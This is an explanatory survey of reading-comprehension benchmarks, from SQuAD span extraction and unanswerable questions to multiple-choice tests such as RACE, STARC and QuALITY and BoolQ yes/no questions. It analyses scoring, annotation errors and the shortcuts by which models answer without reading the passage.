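Software assigned these types to the answers in the development set. It first separated numerical answers from the others, then sorted the others by their grammatical structure. A program that recognizes names then split the proper nouns into persons, locations and other entities. Any mistakes these tools made affect the share reported for each type.

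### Predicting a start and an end

Li, Vasardani and colleagues (2022), in *MultiSpanQA*, describe the usual design of a span model. A neural network reads the question and the passage together and gives every word of the passage two probabilities, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there. The score of the span from word k to word l is then their product, as in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019):

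score(k, l) = p_start(k) × p_end(l), where k ≤ l

The model returns the span with the highest score. Suppose the passage describes Rivera as "a linebacker with the Chicago Bears in Super Bowl XX" and the question is which team he played for. The model might give "Chicago" a start probability of 0.6 and "Bears" 0.3, and give "Bears" an end probability of 0.7 and "XX" 0.2. "Chicago Bears" then scores 0.42, "Bears" alone 0.21, and "Chicago Bears in Super Bowl XX" 0.12. The condition k ≤ l is needed because the most likely end can come before the most likely start, and such a pair isn't a span.

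### What the format excludes and what it buys

Workers had to highlight every answer in the passage, so SQuAD has almost no questions about an author's intentions or fairness, and none whose answer a reader has to calculate. Even a perfect score is therefore no evidence that a model can answer such questions.

Copying answers from the passage makes the data cheap to collect. Workers earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes per paragraph, which comes to 60 cents for up to five questions with their answers, or 12 cents each if they wrote all five. The additional gold answers cost about 6 cents each. Scoring is also easy, since few stretches of a paragraph can count as the right answer.

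People often disagree about where an answer begins and ends. On SQuAD 1.1, the version that most later work uses, people score 91.2 on token F1 but 82.3% on exact match (EM). Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute most mismatches between people to inessential words, as when one worker marks "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the only gold answer, the shorter one gets an F1 of 0.67 and an EM of 0.

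Having several gold answers helps only when one of them has the same boundaries as the model's answer. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, discuss a question whose three gold answers all describe a round trip through the sites of Milan. The three differ only in whether they include the opening words and the limit of 10 km. A model that answers "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is factually correct but still gets an EM of 0.

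Finding exact answer boundaries was also a large part of SQuAD's difficulty for early systems. Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression model chose the right sentence for 79.3% of questions but gave an exactly correct answer to only 40%. It made errors within the right sentence about twice as often as it chose the wrong sentence, though some of the errors within the right sentence came from picking a different phrase altogether.

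### Answers in several pieces

A single span also fails when the answer is a list. Li and colleagues give the example question "Which countries does the Danube flow through?" Their passage names Germany as the source, gives the river's length, and then lists nine more countries. Any span that contains all ten countries also contains "the Danube flows southeast for 2,850 km".

*How Many Answers Should I Give?* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2023) distinguishes two properties that earlier papers had confused. A question is multi-answer if a complete reply must name several things, and an annotation is multi-span if the dataset stores those things as separate stretches of text. A SQuAD worker asked for Canada's official languages could highlight "English and French" as one span. Storing the two languages separately records how many answers there are, so a grader can count how many the model found.

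MultiSpanQA contains 6,536 questions whose answers each have between 2 and 21 spans, with 80% having two or three. The questions come from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages. In 82.6% of cases, the answer is complete only when all the spans are present. In another 9.6%, each span is correct under different circumstances. For instance, Toyota stopped selling the Matrix in the United States in 2013 and in Canada in 2014, so a question about the last year it was sold has two answers.

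For such lists, precision and recall count whole spans instead of words. A complete answer loses precision if the gold list is incomplete. The original annotators had marked only nine of the ten Danube countries, so a model that returned all ten would have been marked wrong on the one they missed. Li and colleagues' annotators corrected the spans in 22% of the items. Their best model scored 59.3 when spans had to match exactly and 76.5 with credit for partial matches, so span boundaries affect scores here too.

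A model needs a way to decide how many spans to return. The model in *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (Segal, Efrat and colleagues, 2019) labels every word of the passage as part of an answer or not, so it can return any number of spans. The Multi-Type Multi-Span Network first predicts the number of spans, then takes that many of the highest-scoring spans that don't overlap. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches, labelling scored 3.8 points higher on DROP (62.9 against 59.1) and 14.7 points higher on MultiSpanQA (64.9 against 50.2).

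Their analysis of the questions suggests a reason. About 72% of DROP's questions reveal the number of answers without the passage, as in "Which two players completed 1-yard TD pass?", compared with 22% of MultiSpanQA's. DROP's crowdworkers had the passage in front of them, so they knew how many answers it contained and can have revealed the number in their questions. People who type a question into a search engine usually don't know the number.

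Longer lists are common in practice. *ListReader* (Cui, Hu and Hu, 2021) collected how-to questions whose answers average 7.4 separate spans. On *ViQA-COVID* (2025), a Vietnamese dataset about the pandemic, models were fairly accurate on single spans but had trouble with multiple spans, especially on exact match.

### Distracting sentences

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has its answer somewhere in the paragraph. A model can therefore do well by finding a phrase of the right type near some words from the question, without checking that the text says what was asked. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this by adding one sentence to the end of the paragraph. The sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it, and the correct answer stays the same. They produced it in four steps:

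1. A program alters the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Hand-written rules turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
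4. Five crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

The program then tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. In one case, the paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A network called BiDAF answered correctly at first, but it answered "Jeff Dean" after a sentence was added about "Quarterback Jeff Dean", who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

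Across sixteen published models and 1,000 questions, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but part of that drop reflects ordinary mistakes, because the scoring kept the worst of up to five attempts. The comparison is fairer with a single added sentence chosen at random, where people scored 89.2 and the models averaged 46.6. In four models that Jia and Liang examined more closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers were phrases from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

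The errors also exposed a weakness of predicting the start and end separately. The added sentence sometimes changed the end BiDAF predicted but not the start, so the answer spanned more than one sentence. In 5% of the single network's failures, the predicted answer was over 29 words long, longer than any gold answer in the development set.

Training BiDAF on altered paragraphs raised its score on them from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the extra sentence to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained network scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a few particular names as answers.

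These paragraphs were designed to mislead, and ordinary text might be kinder. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the original procedure on new text and ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the results. On fresh Wikipedia paragraphs the models scored about as well as before, so years of competition on one test set had not inflated their scores. On other sources they lost ground:

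| Source of the new passages | Average drop in model F1 | Drop in human F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The crowdworkers followed nearly the same instructions each time, so the drops are due to the text and not to a different style of question. The human readers were the researchers, who had practised on 500 SQuAD questions. A high SQuAD score therefore reflected a real skill, but that skill depended on encyclopedic prose far more than human reading does.

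### Questions without an answer

SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model checks that the text supports its answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced it in *Know What You Don't Know*, combining the existing SQuAD questions with 53,775 new ones that the paragraph doesn't answer. A model can therefore answer with either a span from the paragraph or "unanswerable".

Crowdworkers wrote the new questions with the old ones on screen as models of style. Each question had to concern things the paragraph mentions, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the bait is the name of the act. The researchers checked 100 of these questions by hand:

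| How the question departs from the passage | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different name, number or date | 21% | The passage gives a forecast from a third report; the question asks about the fourth |
| Antonym | 20% | An extinction let rainforests spread; the question asks which extinction made them decline |
| Mutually exclusive condition | 15% | A service was free for some subscribers; the question asks what was free unconditionally |
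| Negation added or removed | 9% | Pharmacies outsource some work; the question asks what they have never outsourced |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Troops left a city and came back; the question asks when they left for good |
| Other missing information | 24% | The passage says which bacterium caused the Black Death; the question asks who discovered it |
| Answerable after all | 7% | |

On an unanswerable question, a model gets 1 on both EM and F1 if it abstains and 0 if it gives any answer. The span models of the time estimated the probability that a question had no answer, and abstained when that probability exceeded a threshold chosen on the development set. A model that abstains on every question scores 48.9 on the test set, because 48.9% of the test questions are unanswerable.

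The best system that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tried had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. Trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, the same design scored 66.3, while people scored 89.5. The system closed only a third of the gap between the score for always abstaining and a perfect score. On unanswerable questions, about half of its wrong answers exactly matched the plausible but incorrect answer in the passage, as did about half of people's wrong answers.

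Carefully written unanswerable questions made the dataset harder for models than automatically generated ones did. The best score on the SQuAD 2.0 development set was 67.6, compared with 89.6 when the researchers instead used a program to alter questions and 83.0 when they paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article.

Unanswerable questions from real users are often less subtle than those in SQuAD 2.0. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticizes earlier work for treating them all as one kind. In a sample of 100 unanswerable searches from Natural Questions, it found that 20 weren't questions, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) lists further causes, including false assumptions in the question and answers that exist on the web but not on the page the search returned. SQuAD 2.0 mainly tests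 whether a model can detect a small mismatch between a question and a paragraph on the same subject, so it is a weak test of how the model handles a garbled request.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuned span models have outscored humans on both versions. On Stanford University's leaderboard, the best SQuAD 1.1 entry has an EM of 90.6 and an F1 of 95.7, compared with 82.3 and 91.2 for humans. The best SQuAD 2.0 entry has an EM of 90.9 and an F1 of 93.2, compared with 86.8 and 89.5 for humans. Both entries date from the summer of 2021.

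Sekharan and colleagues ran newer models on 10,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set. They told each model to answer from the passage or return an empty reply. Some models received only this prompt, and others first trained on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions. Splitting the results by kind of question shows where the differences come from:

| Model | EM, all questions | EM, answerable | Correct abstentions, unanswerable |
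|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompt only | 85.2 | 78.9% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt only | 86.7 | 84.6% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 56.9 | 64.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 90.9 | 93.8% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 94.2 | 93.9% | 94.6% |

After training, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, scores almost six points higher overall than Claude Opus 4.6, although it is worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. Its whole lead comes from matching the wording of the gold answers. Claude missed 1,053 answerable questions. It abstained on 165 of them and gave an answer that matched no gold answer on the other 888. A model grader judged 95% of those 888 answers to be complete and supported by the passage. At this level, EM mostly measures how well a model has learned where SQuAD's crowdworkers tended to begin and end answers. Some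 models may also have seen the development set before, since its questions and answers have been public for years.

The abstention scores are also high enough for label errors to matter. If 7% of the "unanswerable" questions do have an answer, as the 2018 sample suggests, about 350 of the 5,010 in this test are mislabelled. Claude answered 426 of the 5,010, and the grader accepted 90% of those answers. Mislabelling could therefore explain a large part of Claude's apparent errors, although a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate and the grader may have made the same mistakes as Claude. By the same estimate, a careful reader would agree with only about 93% of the labels. The trained 70B model matched 94.6%, so it may have learned to recognize how crowdworkers phrase trick questions as well as to notice when the passage lacks an answer.

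A good abstention score under these instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it should elsewhere. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 20 models from 2024 and 2025, using questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more, so a SQuAD 2.0 score partly reflects the instruction that allows an empty reply.

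## Answers chosen from options: MCTest, RACE and later exam-style tests

The writer of a multiple-choice question can word the answer freely instead of highlighting it in the passage, as SQuAD's crowdworkers had to. Exams can therefore ask for a passage's main idea, the author's attitude, or a fact that the text only implies. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected such questions from English exams for Chinese school students. One asks what the author thinks of industry awards for quieter appliances, with the options "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent". Another gives a park's opening times, 8 am to 5 pm, and asks how many hours it is open.

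The reader chooses the best of four options instead of producing an answer. The difficulty depends on the wrong options, called distractors, because if all three are absurd, even a difficult question can be answered without understanding the passage. A good distractor attracts people who skimmed or misread the passage, but someone who understood it can still see that the option is wrong.

### A RACE question and its wrong options

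One RACE passage is set in an English village about 150 years ago, when the person who received a letter had to pay the postage. A mailman brings a letter for Alice Brown, who looks at the envelope, hands it back, and says she doesn't have enough money. A gentleman pays for her, and she then explains that she didn't need the letter. Her fiancé had told her he would mark the envelope with a cross if he was well and a circle if he had found work. The question is why she handed the letter back.

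| Option | What makes it tempting | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| A. She didn't know whose letter it was | She studies the envelope before returning it | The mailman reads out her name, and she answers to it |
| B. She had no money to pay the postage | She gives this reason herself | It is an excuse, as her later explanation shows |
| C. She received the letter but didn't want to open it | She does hand it back unopened | It leaves out the reason, which is that she already had Tom's news |
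| D. She already knew what was written in the letter | | Correct answer |

Option B is the most misleading, because a reader who matches the question to the nearest similar words will choose it. To reject it, the reader has to connect Alice's excuse with a conversation several sentences later. Option D isn't strictly true either, since Alice says there is nothing in the envelope. It is the gold answer because the other three are worse, and a model writing its own answer would be unlikely to phrase it that way.

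### MCTest

For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid crowdworkers to write short stories for young children and four questions about each one. The dataset has 660 stories and 2,640 questions. The stories are fiction, so a system can't look up the answers elsewhere. Apart from names, workers could use only words from a list of about 8,000 that a seven-year-old is likely to know. For each story, they had to write at least two questions that required more than one sentence of the story to answer.

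Richardson and colleagues noticed that if only one option occurs in the story, it must be the right one. For MC500, the later and larger set of 500 stories, they therefore used software to check that whenever the correct answer occurred in the story, at least two wrong answers did too. The wrong answers can still be implausible. One story is about a badly behaved turtle, and a question asks for his name. The options are Fries, Pudding, James and Jane. All four words are in the story, but two are foods, so a reader who hasn't seen the story has roughly an even chance of choosing the right answer, James.

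Ten other workers answered the questions for each story. After Richardson and colleagues removed those who got fewer than 80% right, the rest averaged 96.9% on MC500 and 97.7% on MC160, the first batch of 160 stories. The baseline program moved a window along the story and counted how many words it shared with the question and each option, giving more weight to rare words. It also penalized options whose words were far from the question's words in the story. It scored 56.7% on the MC500 test questions and 66.3% on those of MC160, well above the 25% expected by chance. On MC500, the program did almost as well on questions that needed several sentences (56.1%) as on those that needed only one (57.4%), but on MC160 the gap was 18 points. The workers who wrote the questions decided which ones needed several sentences, and they may have included some that could be answered from one.

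### RACE

MCTest was too small to train the neural networks developed in the following years. RACE has 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages, which average 322 words. Teachers in China wrote them for students aged 12 to 18. To build RACE, Lai and colleagues collected about 520,000 questions from three free websites, then dropped duplicates, questions that relied on pictures or tables, and those without exactly four options.

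To find out what the questions require, they had two crowdworkers label each of 500 questions. They compared the results with labels for SQuAD from the NewsQA study:

| What the question requires | RACE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 15.8% | 39.8% |
| Recognizing a paraphrase | 19.2% | 34.3% |
| Reasoning from one sentence | 33.4% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning from several sentences | 25.8% | 11.9% |
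| No clear or single answer | 5.8% | 5.4% |

Different people labelled the two datasets, and telling a paraphrase from one-sentence reasoning takes judgement. But the difference in word matching is probably too large to be explained by inconsistent labelling. It is also consistent with the first model scores. The MCTest window method scored only 32.2% on RACE, and two neural networks scored 43.3% and 44.1%. The first network had scored 73.6% on CNN.

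The crowdworkers scored 73.3% on RACE, with 85.1% on the middle-school questions and 69.4% on the high-school ones. Lai and colleagues also give a human "ceiling" of 94.5%, which is the share of questions they judged to have one clear answer. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) asked three crowdworkers to judge each of 648 RACE questions, and all three agreed that 18.3% of the questions had no single correct answer. From these judgements they estimated a ceiling of 88.8%. Twelve university students they tested in a laboratory scored 84.7%. By then RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had reached 82.9%, so RACE had little room left to show improvement three years after its release.

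### Choosing an answer without the passage

Some wrong options in RACE can be ruled out without reading the passage. Berzak and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on only the questions and options, and it answered 47.1% of the questions correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. Given only the options, it answered 40.0% correctly. Crowdworkers who had the question and options but no passage answered 39.3% correctly.

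Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, did the same with another language model, ELECTRA, on three tests. These were RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE; CosmosQA, which requires common sense about everyday situations; and ReClor, which comes from admission tests for graduate and law schools.

| Test | Model | With passage | Without passage |
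|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | RoBERTa | 82.9% | 47.1% |
| RACE++ | ELECTRA | 85.0% | 57.3% |
| CosmosQA | ELECTRA | 84.5% | 68.5% |
| ReClor | ELECTRA | 69.8% | 51.8% |

Some of this is ordinary general knowledge. In one RACE++ question, the passage says that Mina's sister is called Emma, and the options for the sister's name are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Anyone can reject David. Liusie and colleagues measure such losses with the effective number of options, which they calculate from the probability pᵢ that the passage-free model gives each option:

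N = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

N is 4 if the model finds all four options equally likely, 3 if it rules out David and finds the other three names equally likely, and 1 if it is certain of one answer. A test writer can treat a low N as a warning that a question may be answerable without the passage. Three graduate students, also working without passages, answered 92% of the 100 questions with the lowest N correctly, but 32% of the 100 with the highest.

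Other clues are specific to one dataset. ELECTRA scored 54.0% on CosmosQA without passages after training only on RACE++, compared with 68.5% after training on CosmosQA. About two-thirds of its advantage over chance therefore carried over from RACE++, and the rest came from training on CosmosQA. Berzak and colleagues found that RoBERTa and people both guessed correctly on 18% of RACE questions. Their overlap would be about the same if their guesses were independent, since multiplying their accuracy rates, 47.1% and 39.3%, gives 18.5%. People and models may agree on the most obvious questions, as the graduate students did, but over the whole test RoBERTa seems to have relied largely on patterns that people don't notice.

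In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed the passages only during training, then tested the BERT model on complete questions. It scored 48.1% on RACE's middle-school questions and 51.5% on the high-school ones, compared with 75.6% and 64.7% after normal training. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 29%, so length alone explains little of these scores. On MC500, which had only 1,200 training questions to learn patterns from, BERT trained without passages scored 38.7%.

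Answers can be as easy to guess on a hard exam as on an easy one. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) covers exams at four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (close to native). A model without the passages scored between 48.6% and 51.4% at every level. With the passages, it scored 90.4% at B1 but 56.9% at C1, the second-highest level. The paper reasonably concludes that the advanced exams are harder because of what they ask readers to understand. But the passages raised the model's C1 score by only 5.5 points, so that score is very little evidence of reading.

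### STARC: a purpose for every wrong option

Berzak and colleagues designed the STARC annotation scheme to make guessing harder and wrong answers more informative. The writer marks the critical span, the part of the passage needed to answer the question, and then writes four options with fixed roles. In the example below, the passage is about Bolivia's exemption from a 1961 drugs convention, and the question is what the convention was for. The critical span describes the convention as the framework that governs international drugs policy.

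| Option | Role | Example | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, usually in new words | Regulating international policy on drugs | The reader found the critical span and understood it |
| B | A plausible misreading of the critical span | Discussing whether indigenous people in Bolivia should be allowed to chew coca leaves | The reader found the right place but misunderstood it |
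| C | Refers to another part of the passage, the distractor span | Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution | The reader took in some of the passage but connected the wrong part to the question |
| D | Plausible beforehand, but with no support in the passage | Negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers | The reader may have relied on general knowledge, and shows no sign of having understood the passage |

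A reader can also choose any of these by guessing, so the scheme is more useful for comparing totals than for diagnosing a single mistake. Berzak and colleagues applied it in OneStopQA, which has 486 questions on paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, each written at three levels of difficulty. RoBERTa got 86.0% right and chose B 8.9% of the time, C 3.0% and D 2.1%. Crowdworkers got 80.7% right and chose B 10.3% of the time, C 6.8% and D 2.2%. B was the most common error for both, but people chose C more than twice as often as the model, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

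Without the passage, RoBERTa's accuracy on OneStopQA was 37.2%, ten points lower than on RACE. Its wrong choices were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for D. People scored 31.9%, partly because the questions had been screened for guessability. In a pilot, participants guessed each answer before reading the paragraph, and the researchers marked questions for revision if more than 60% guessed correctly.

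The fixed roles of OneStopQA's answer options give models a different clue to the correct answer. Option A, the correct one, is always something that the passage states or directly implies, so a model can often find it by choosing the best-supported statement. Given the passage but not the question, RoBERTa scored 68.8% on OneStopQA, compared with 60.8% on RACE.

### Tests that resist skimming and guessing

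Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching for a phrase. Their 6,737 questions are about stories and magazine articles that average about 5,000 tokens. One asks how a character feels about the rest of the crew. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, and checked each question in two ways:

1. Five people saw the question and options, then had 40 seconds to search the text and another 5 to choose. If most of them were wrong, the question joined a "hard" subset, which makes up half of the dataset.
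2. Three or five others read the whole text without a time limit. They answered the question, judged whether it was clear, and named the best distractor, which gave the writers feedback on their wrong options.

The majority answer of three new readers was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The best model of the time scored 55.4% overall and 46.7% on the hard questions. It received only excerpts because it couldn't take in a whole article. It still scored 43.3% overall without any of the article, so the time limit, which filtered out questions that a quick search could answer, had left in some that could be guessed.

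Hard questions don't usually require the whole text, either. The untimed readers judged that a hard question needed at least a third of the text only 26% of the time, compared with 22% for the easier questions. *L-Eval* (2023), which reused 202 QuALITY questions in a collection of long-text tests, likewise found that extracting the right paragraphs was enough for most of them. QuALITY therefore tests whether a model can interpret a few paragraphs once it has found them, more than whether it can keep track of an entire story.

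*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) took the opposite approach, with passages of only 74 words on average but much more difficult reasoning. Its 6,138 questions come mostly from the GMAT and LSAT, the American business and law school admission tests. In one passage, drivers who always use headlights have fewer collisions in places where daytime use is optional, yet making headlights compulsory doesn't reduce collisions. The test-taker has to choose the fact that would explain this, which is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it. The passage doesn't contain this information, so no span could answer the question.

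Even questions by professional test writers contain clues to the answer. In ReClor's training questions, an option containing the word "motive" was correct 65% of the time, although the word occurred only 23 times. Yu and colleagues trained several models on the options alone and put the test questions that these models could answer into an "easy" set. Models that were also given the passage and question did well on the easy set but scored close to chance on the remaining "hard" set. Graduate students did about equally well on both, so the hard set is not simply more difficult. The models' low scores on it are less surprising, because similar models were used to select its questions, as with LAMBADA.

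In *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) used much longer texts, from 8,000 to 2 million words. They chose multiple choice because they considered word-overlap scores unreliable and model graders costly and possibly biased. Of the 503 questions, 300 are about documents such as novels, contracts and financial reports. The rest are about code, tables, chat histories and material that a model must learn from, such as a vocabulary book for an unfamiliar language. Writers had to revise a question if three language models all answered it correctly, or if a human expert answered it correctly within three minutes.

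The experts scored 53.7%, GPT-4o scored 50.1%, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored 57.7%. These scores don't show that o1-preview read better than people, because the experts could give up after 15 minutes, whereas a text of median length, 54,000 words, takes more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The three-minute rule had also removed questions that the experts found easy.

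Without the texts, GPT-4o scored 33.1% and four other models scored between 25.8% and 30.0%. Option C is correct for about 30% of the questions, so most of these scores are no better than always answering C. The exception was questions about a single document, on which GPT-4o scored 40.0% without the text and 48.6% with it. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the documents in training.

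These model scores date from 2024 or earlier and are a poor guide to current systems, but researchers still use all three tests. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) measures accuracy on the 115 articles in QuALITY's validation set. Pang and colleagues kept only the test answers secret, so a recent model may already have seen the validation answers in training. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses LongBench v2 and cuts texts that exceed a model's limit, which can remove the evidence for an answer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes ReClor among its tests of methods for estimating a model's confidence.

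### Whether models guess when they have the passage

A model can score 47% on RACE without the passage because the options contain clues to many answers, but a model given the passage may still use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model trained on partial input is a different model, forced to learn from whatever clues remain. Blanking out the passage for a normally trained model isn't a reliable test either, because the model may behave oddly on input unlike anything in its training.

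A better test is to change the passage so that another option becomes correct. In the story about Alice, one could delete the signs on the envelope and make her truly poor. A model that uses the passage would then switch from D to B. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports a similar experiment on pairs of sentences, where the task is to judge whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The experiment took items that a model could solve from part of the input and edited the rest to change the correct answer. Models given the full input could answer correctly despite the misleading clue.

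Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, reached a similar conclusion about 12 large language models. They built a set of 820 commonsense questions to expose reliance on the options alone, and found no such reliance when the models also had the question. Neither study used reading passages, so the evidence for tests like RACE is indirect. Still, it is enough to show that a model that can guess an answer from the options does not necessarily do so.

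*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a low passage-free score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because some are visible only when a model has the full input. Matching words between the passage and an option is a likely example. Si and colleagues tested for it in a normally trained BERT by replacing each wrong option with a sentence from the passage, its words scrambled. One question asks why a woman called Jenny stays at home, and the correct option is that she doesn't have a job. A wrong option became "is tired often . day a 's work after He very". Anyone could reject such options without reading the passage, yet BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 48.3% on the middle-school questions and from 64.7% to 43.3% on the high-school ones. Scrambled options did not appear in BERT's training, so part of the drop may be due to their strangeness, but a model that weighed what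 each option meant would have chosen them much less often.

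## Yes/no answers: BoolQ and paired true/false claims

A yes/no question has no written options, so a model can't find the answer by comparing their wording, as RoBERTa often could on RACE. But guessing at random gets half the questions right. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) argued in *BoolQ* that such questions can still be difficult if they come from people who want to know the answer. Crowdworkers who write statements while looking at the text tend to produce ones that need only surface matching, whereas people typing into a search engine haven't seen the text.

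### Questions from a search engine

Clark and colleagues built the dataset in four steps:

1. A program picked out Google searches that began with one of 13 words, such as "did", "is" or "can", and that had a Wikipedia page among the first five results.
2. An annotator decided, before seeing the page, whether the question was clear and asked for a fact.
3. The annotator looked for a passage on the page that settled the question, and could mark the question "not answerable" if there was none.
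4. The annotator chose yes or no.

BoolQ leaves out the questions without an answer. It has about 16,000 others, of which 9,400 are for training and 3,200 each for development and testing. The passages average 108 tokens, and 62.3% of the answers are "yes". Clark and colleagues sorted a sample by the inference that each question requires:

| Inference | Share | Question | What the passage states | Answer |
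|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38.7% | Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame? | He entered it in 2015 | Yes |
| Example or counterexample | 11.8% | Are there any nuclear power plants in Michigan? | Three plants supply about 30% of its electricity | Yes |
| World knowledge | 8.5% | Was *Designated Survivor* filmed in the White House? | Filming takes place in Toronto | No |
| Implied by the wording | 8.5% | Is static pressure the same as atmospheric pressure? | Aircraft designers try to bring the two close together | No |
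| Missing mention | 6.6% | Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team? | She skated at the 2018 Olympic trials | No |
| Other inference | 25.9% | Is the sea snake the most venomous snake? | The inland taipan has the most toxic venom | No |

Clark and colleagues suggest that people rarely ask easy yes/no questions, because someone who wants a simple fact asks when Obama was born rather than whether he was born in 1962. Negation is also rare in the passages, so to answer "no", the reader usually has to see that one positive statement rules out another. In the skater's case, the reader has to make a subtler judgment about what a writer would have mentioned.

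A recurrent neural network trained only on BoolQ scored 67.5% on the test set, and BERT scored 76.7%. BERT reached 80.4% after extra training on MultiNLI, whose sentence pairs include implications and contradictions. Most of the benefit disappeared when Clark and colleagues removed the contradictions, which fits their point about "no" answers. BERT scored 64.5% on the development set when given only the question, about two points better than always answering "yes".

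BoolQ's human score of 90% is the share of 110 questions on which the dataset's labels matched the answers three of the researchers agreed on. Of the 11 mismatches, six were debatable and five were mistakes by the annotator. Each test question has only one annotator's label, so a careful reader would also score about 90%, and a model that scores well above that is probably reproducing some of the annotators' errors and habits.

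### How much a correct "yes" proves

If a model either knows all the answers or guesses blindly, each correct answer multiplies the odds that it knows them by 1/c, where c is the chance of guessing correctly. This factor is 2 for a balanced yes/no question and 4 for a question with four options. For a SQuAD span it is about 77, if blind guessing matches the random baseline, which got 1.3% exactly right. Ten correct yes/no answers in a row therefore provide the same evidence as five correct choices among four options, a factor of 1,024, and less than two correct spans.

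BoolQ is less informative than a balanced test, because a model that says "yes" by default gets every "yes" question right. Its correct "yes" answers then prove nothing. On 3,200 test questions this strategy would give about 1,994 correct answers. The best BERT model got about 2,574, which is 580 more out of a possible 1,206. The earlier correction for lucky guesses expresses this as a share, with the majority baseline of 62.3% in place of the chance level:

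rescaled score = (0.804 − 0.623) ÷ (1 − 0.623) = 0.48

| BoolQ test set | Accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 62.3% | 0 |
| Recurrent network | 67.5% | 0.14 |
| BERT | 76.7% | 0.38 |
| BERT with MultiNLI | 80.4% | 0.48 |
| Human annotators | 90% | 0.73 |

Taken literally, a score of 0.48 describes a model that can answer 48% of the questions and defaults to "yes" on the rest. About 1,035 of its 2,574 correct answers, or two in five, would then be lucky guesses. Rescaling also magnifies sampling error: with 3,200 questions, the margin of error on BERT's accuracy is about ±1.4 points, which becomes ±3.6 points on the rescaled score. Small differences between models on a yes/no test are therefore weak evidence that one is better at reading comprehension.

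### Small edits that reverse the answer

More questions reduce sampling error, but they don't show whether a model is relying on a pattern that happens to suit the dataset. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests for this by editing existing test items slightly, usually in ways that change the correct answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. This is nearly the reverse of Jia and Liang's method for SQuAD, which changed the passage but kept the answer.

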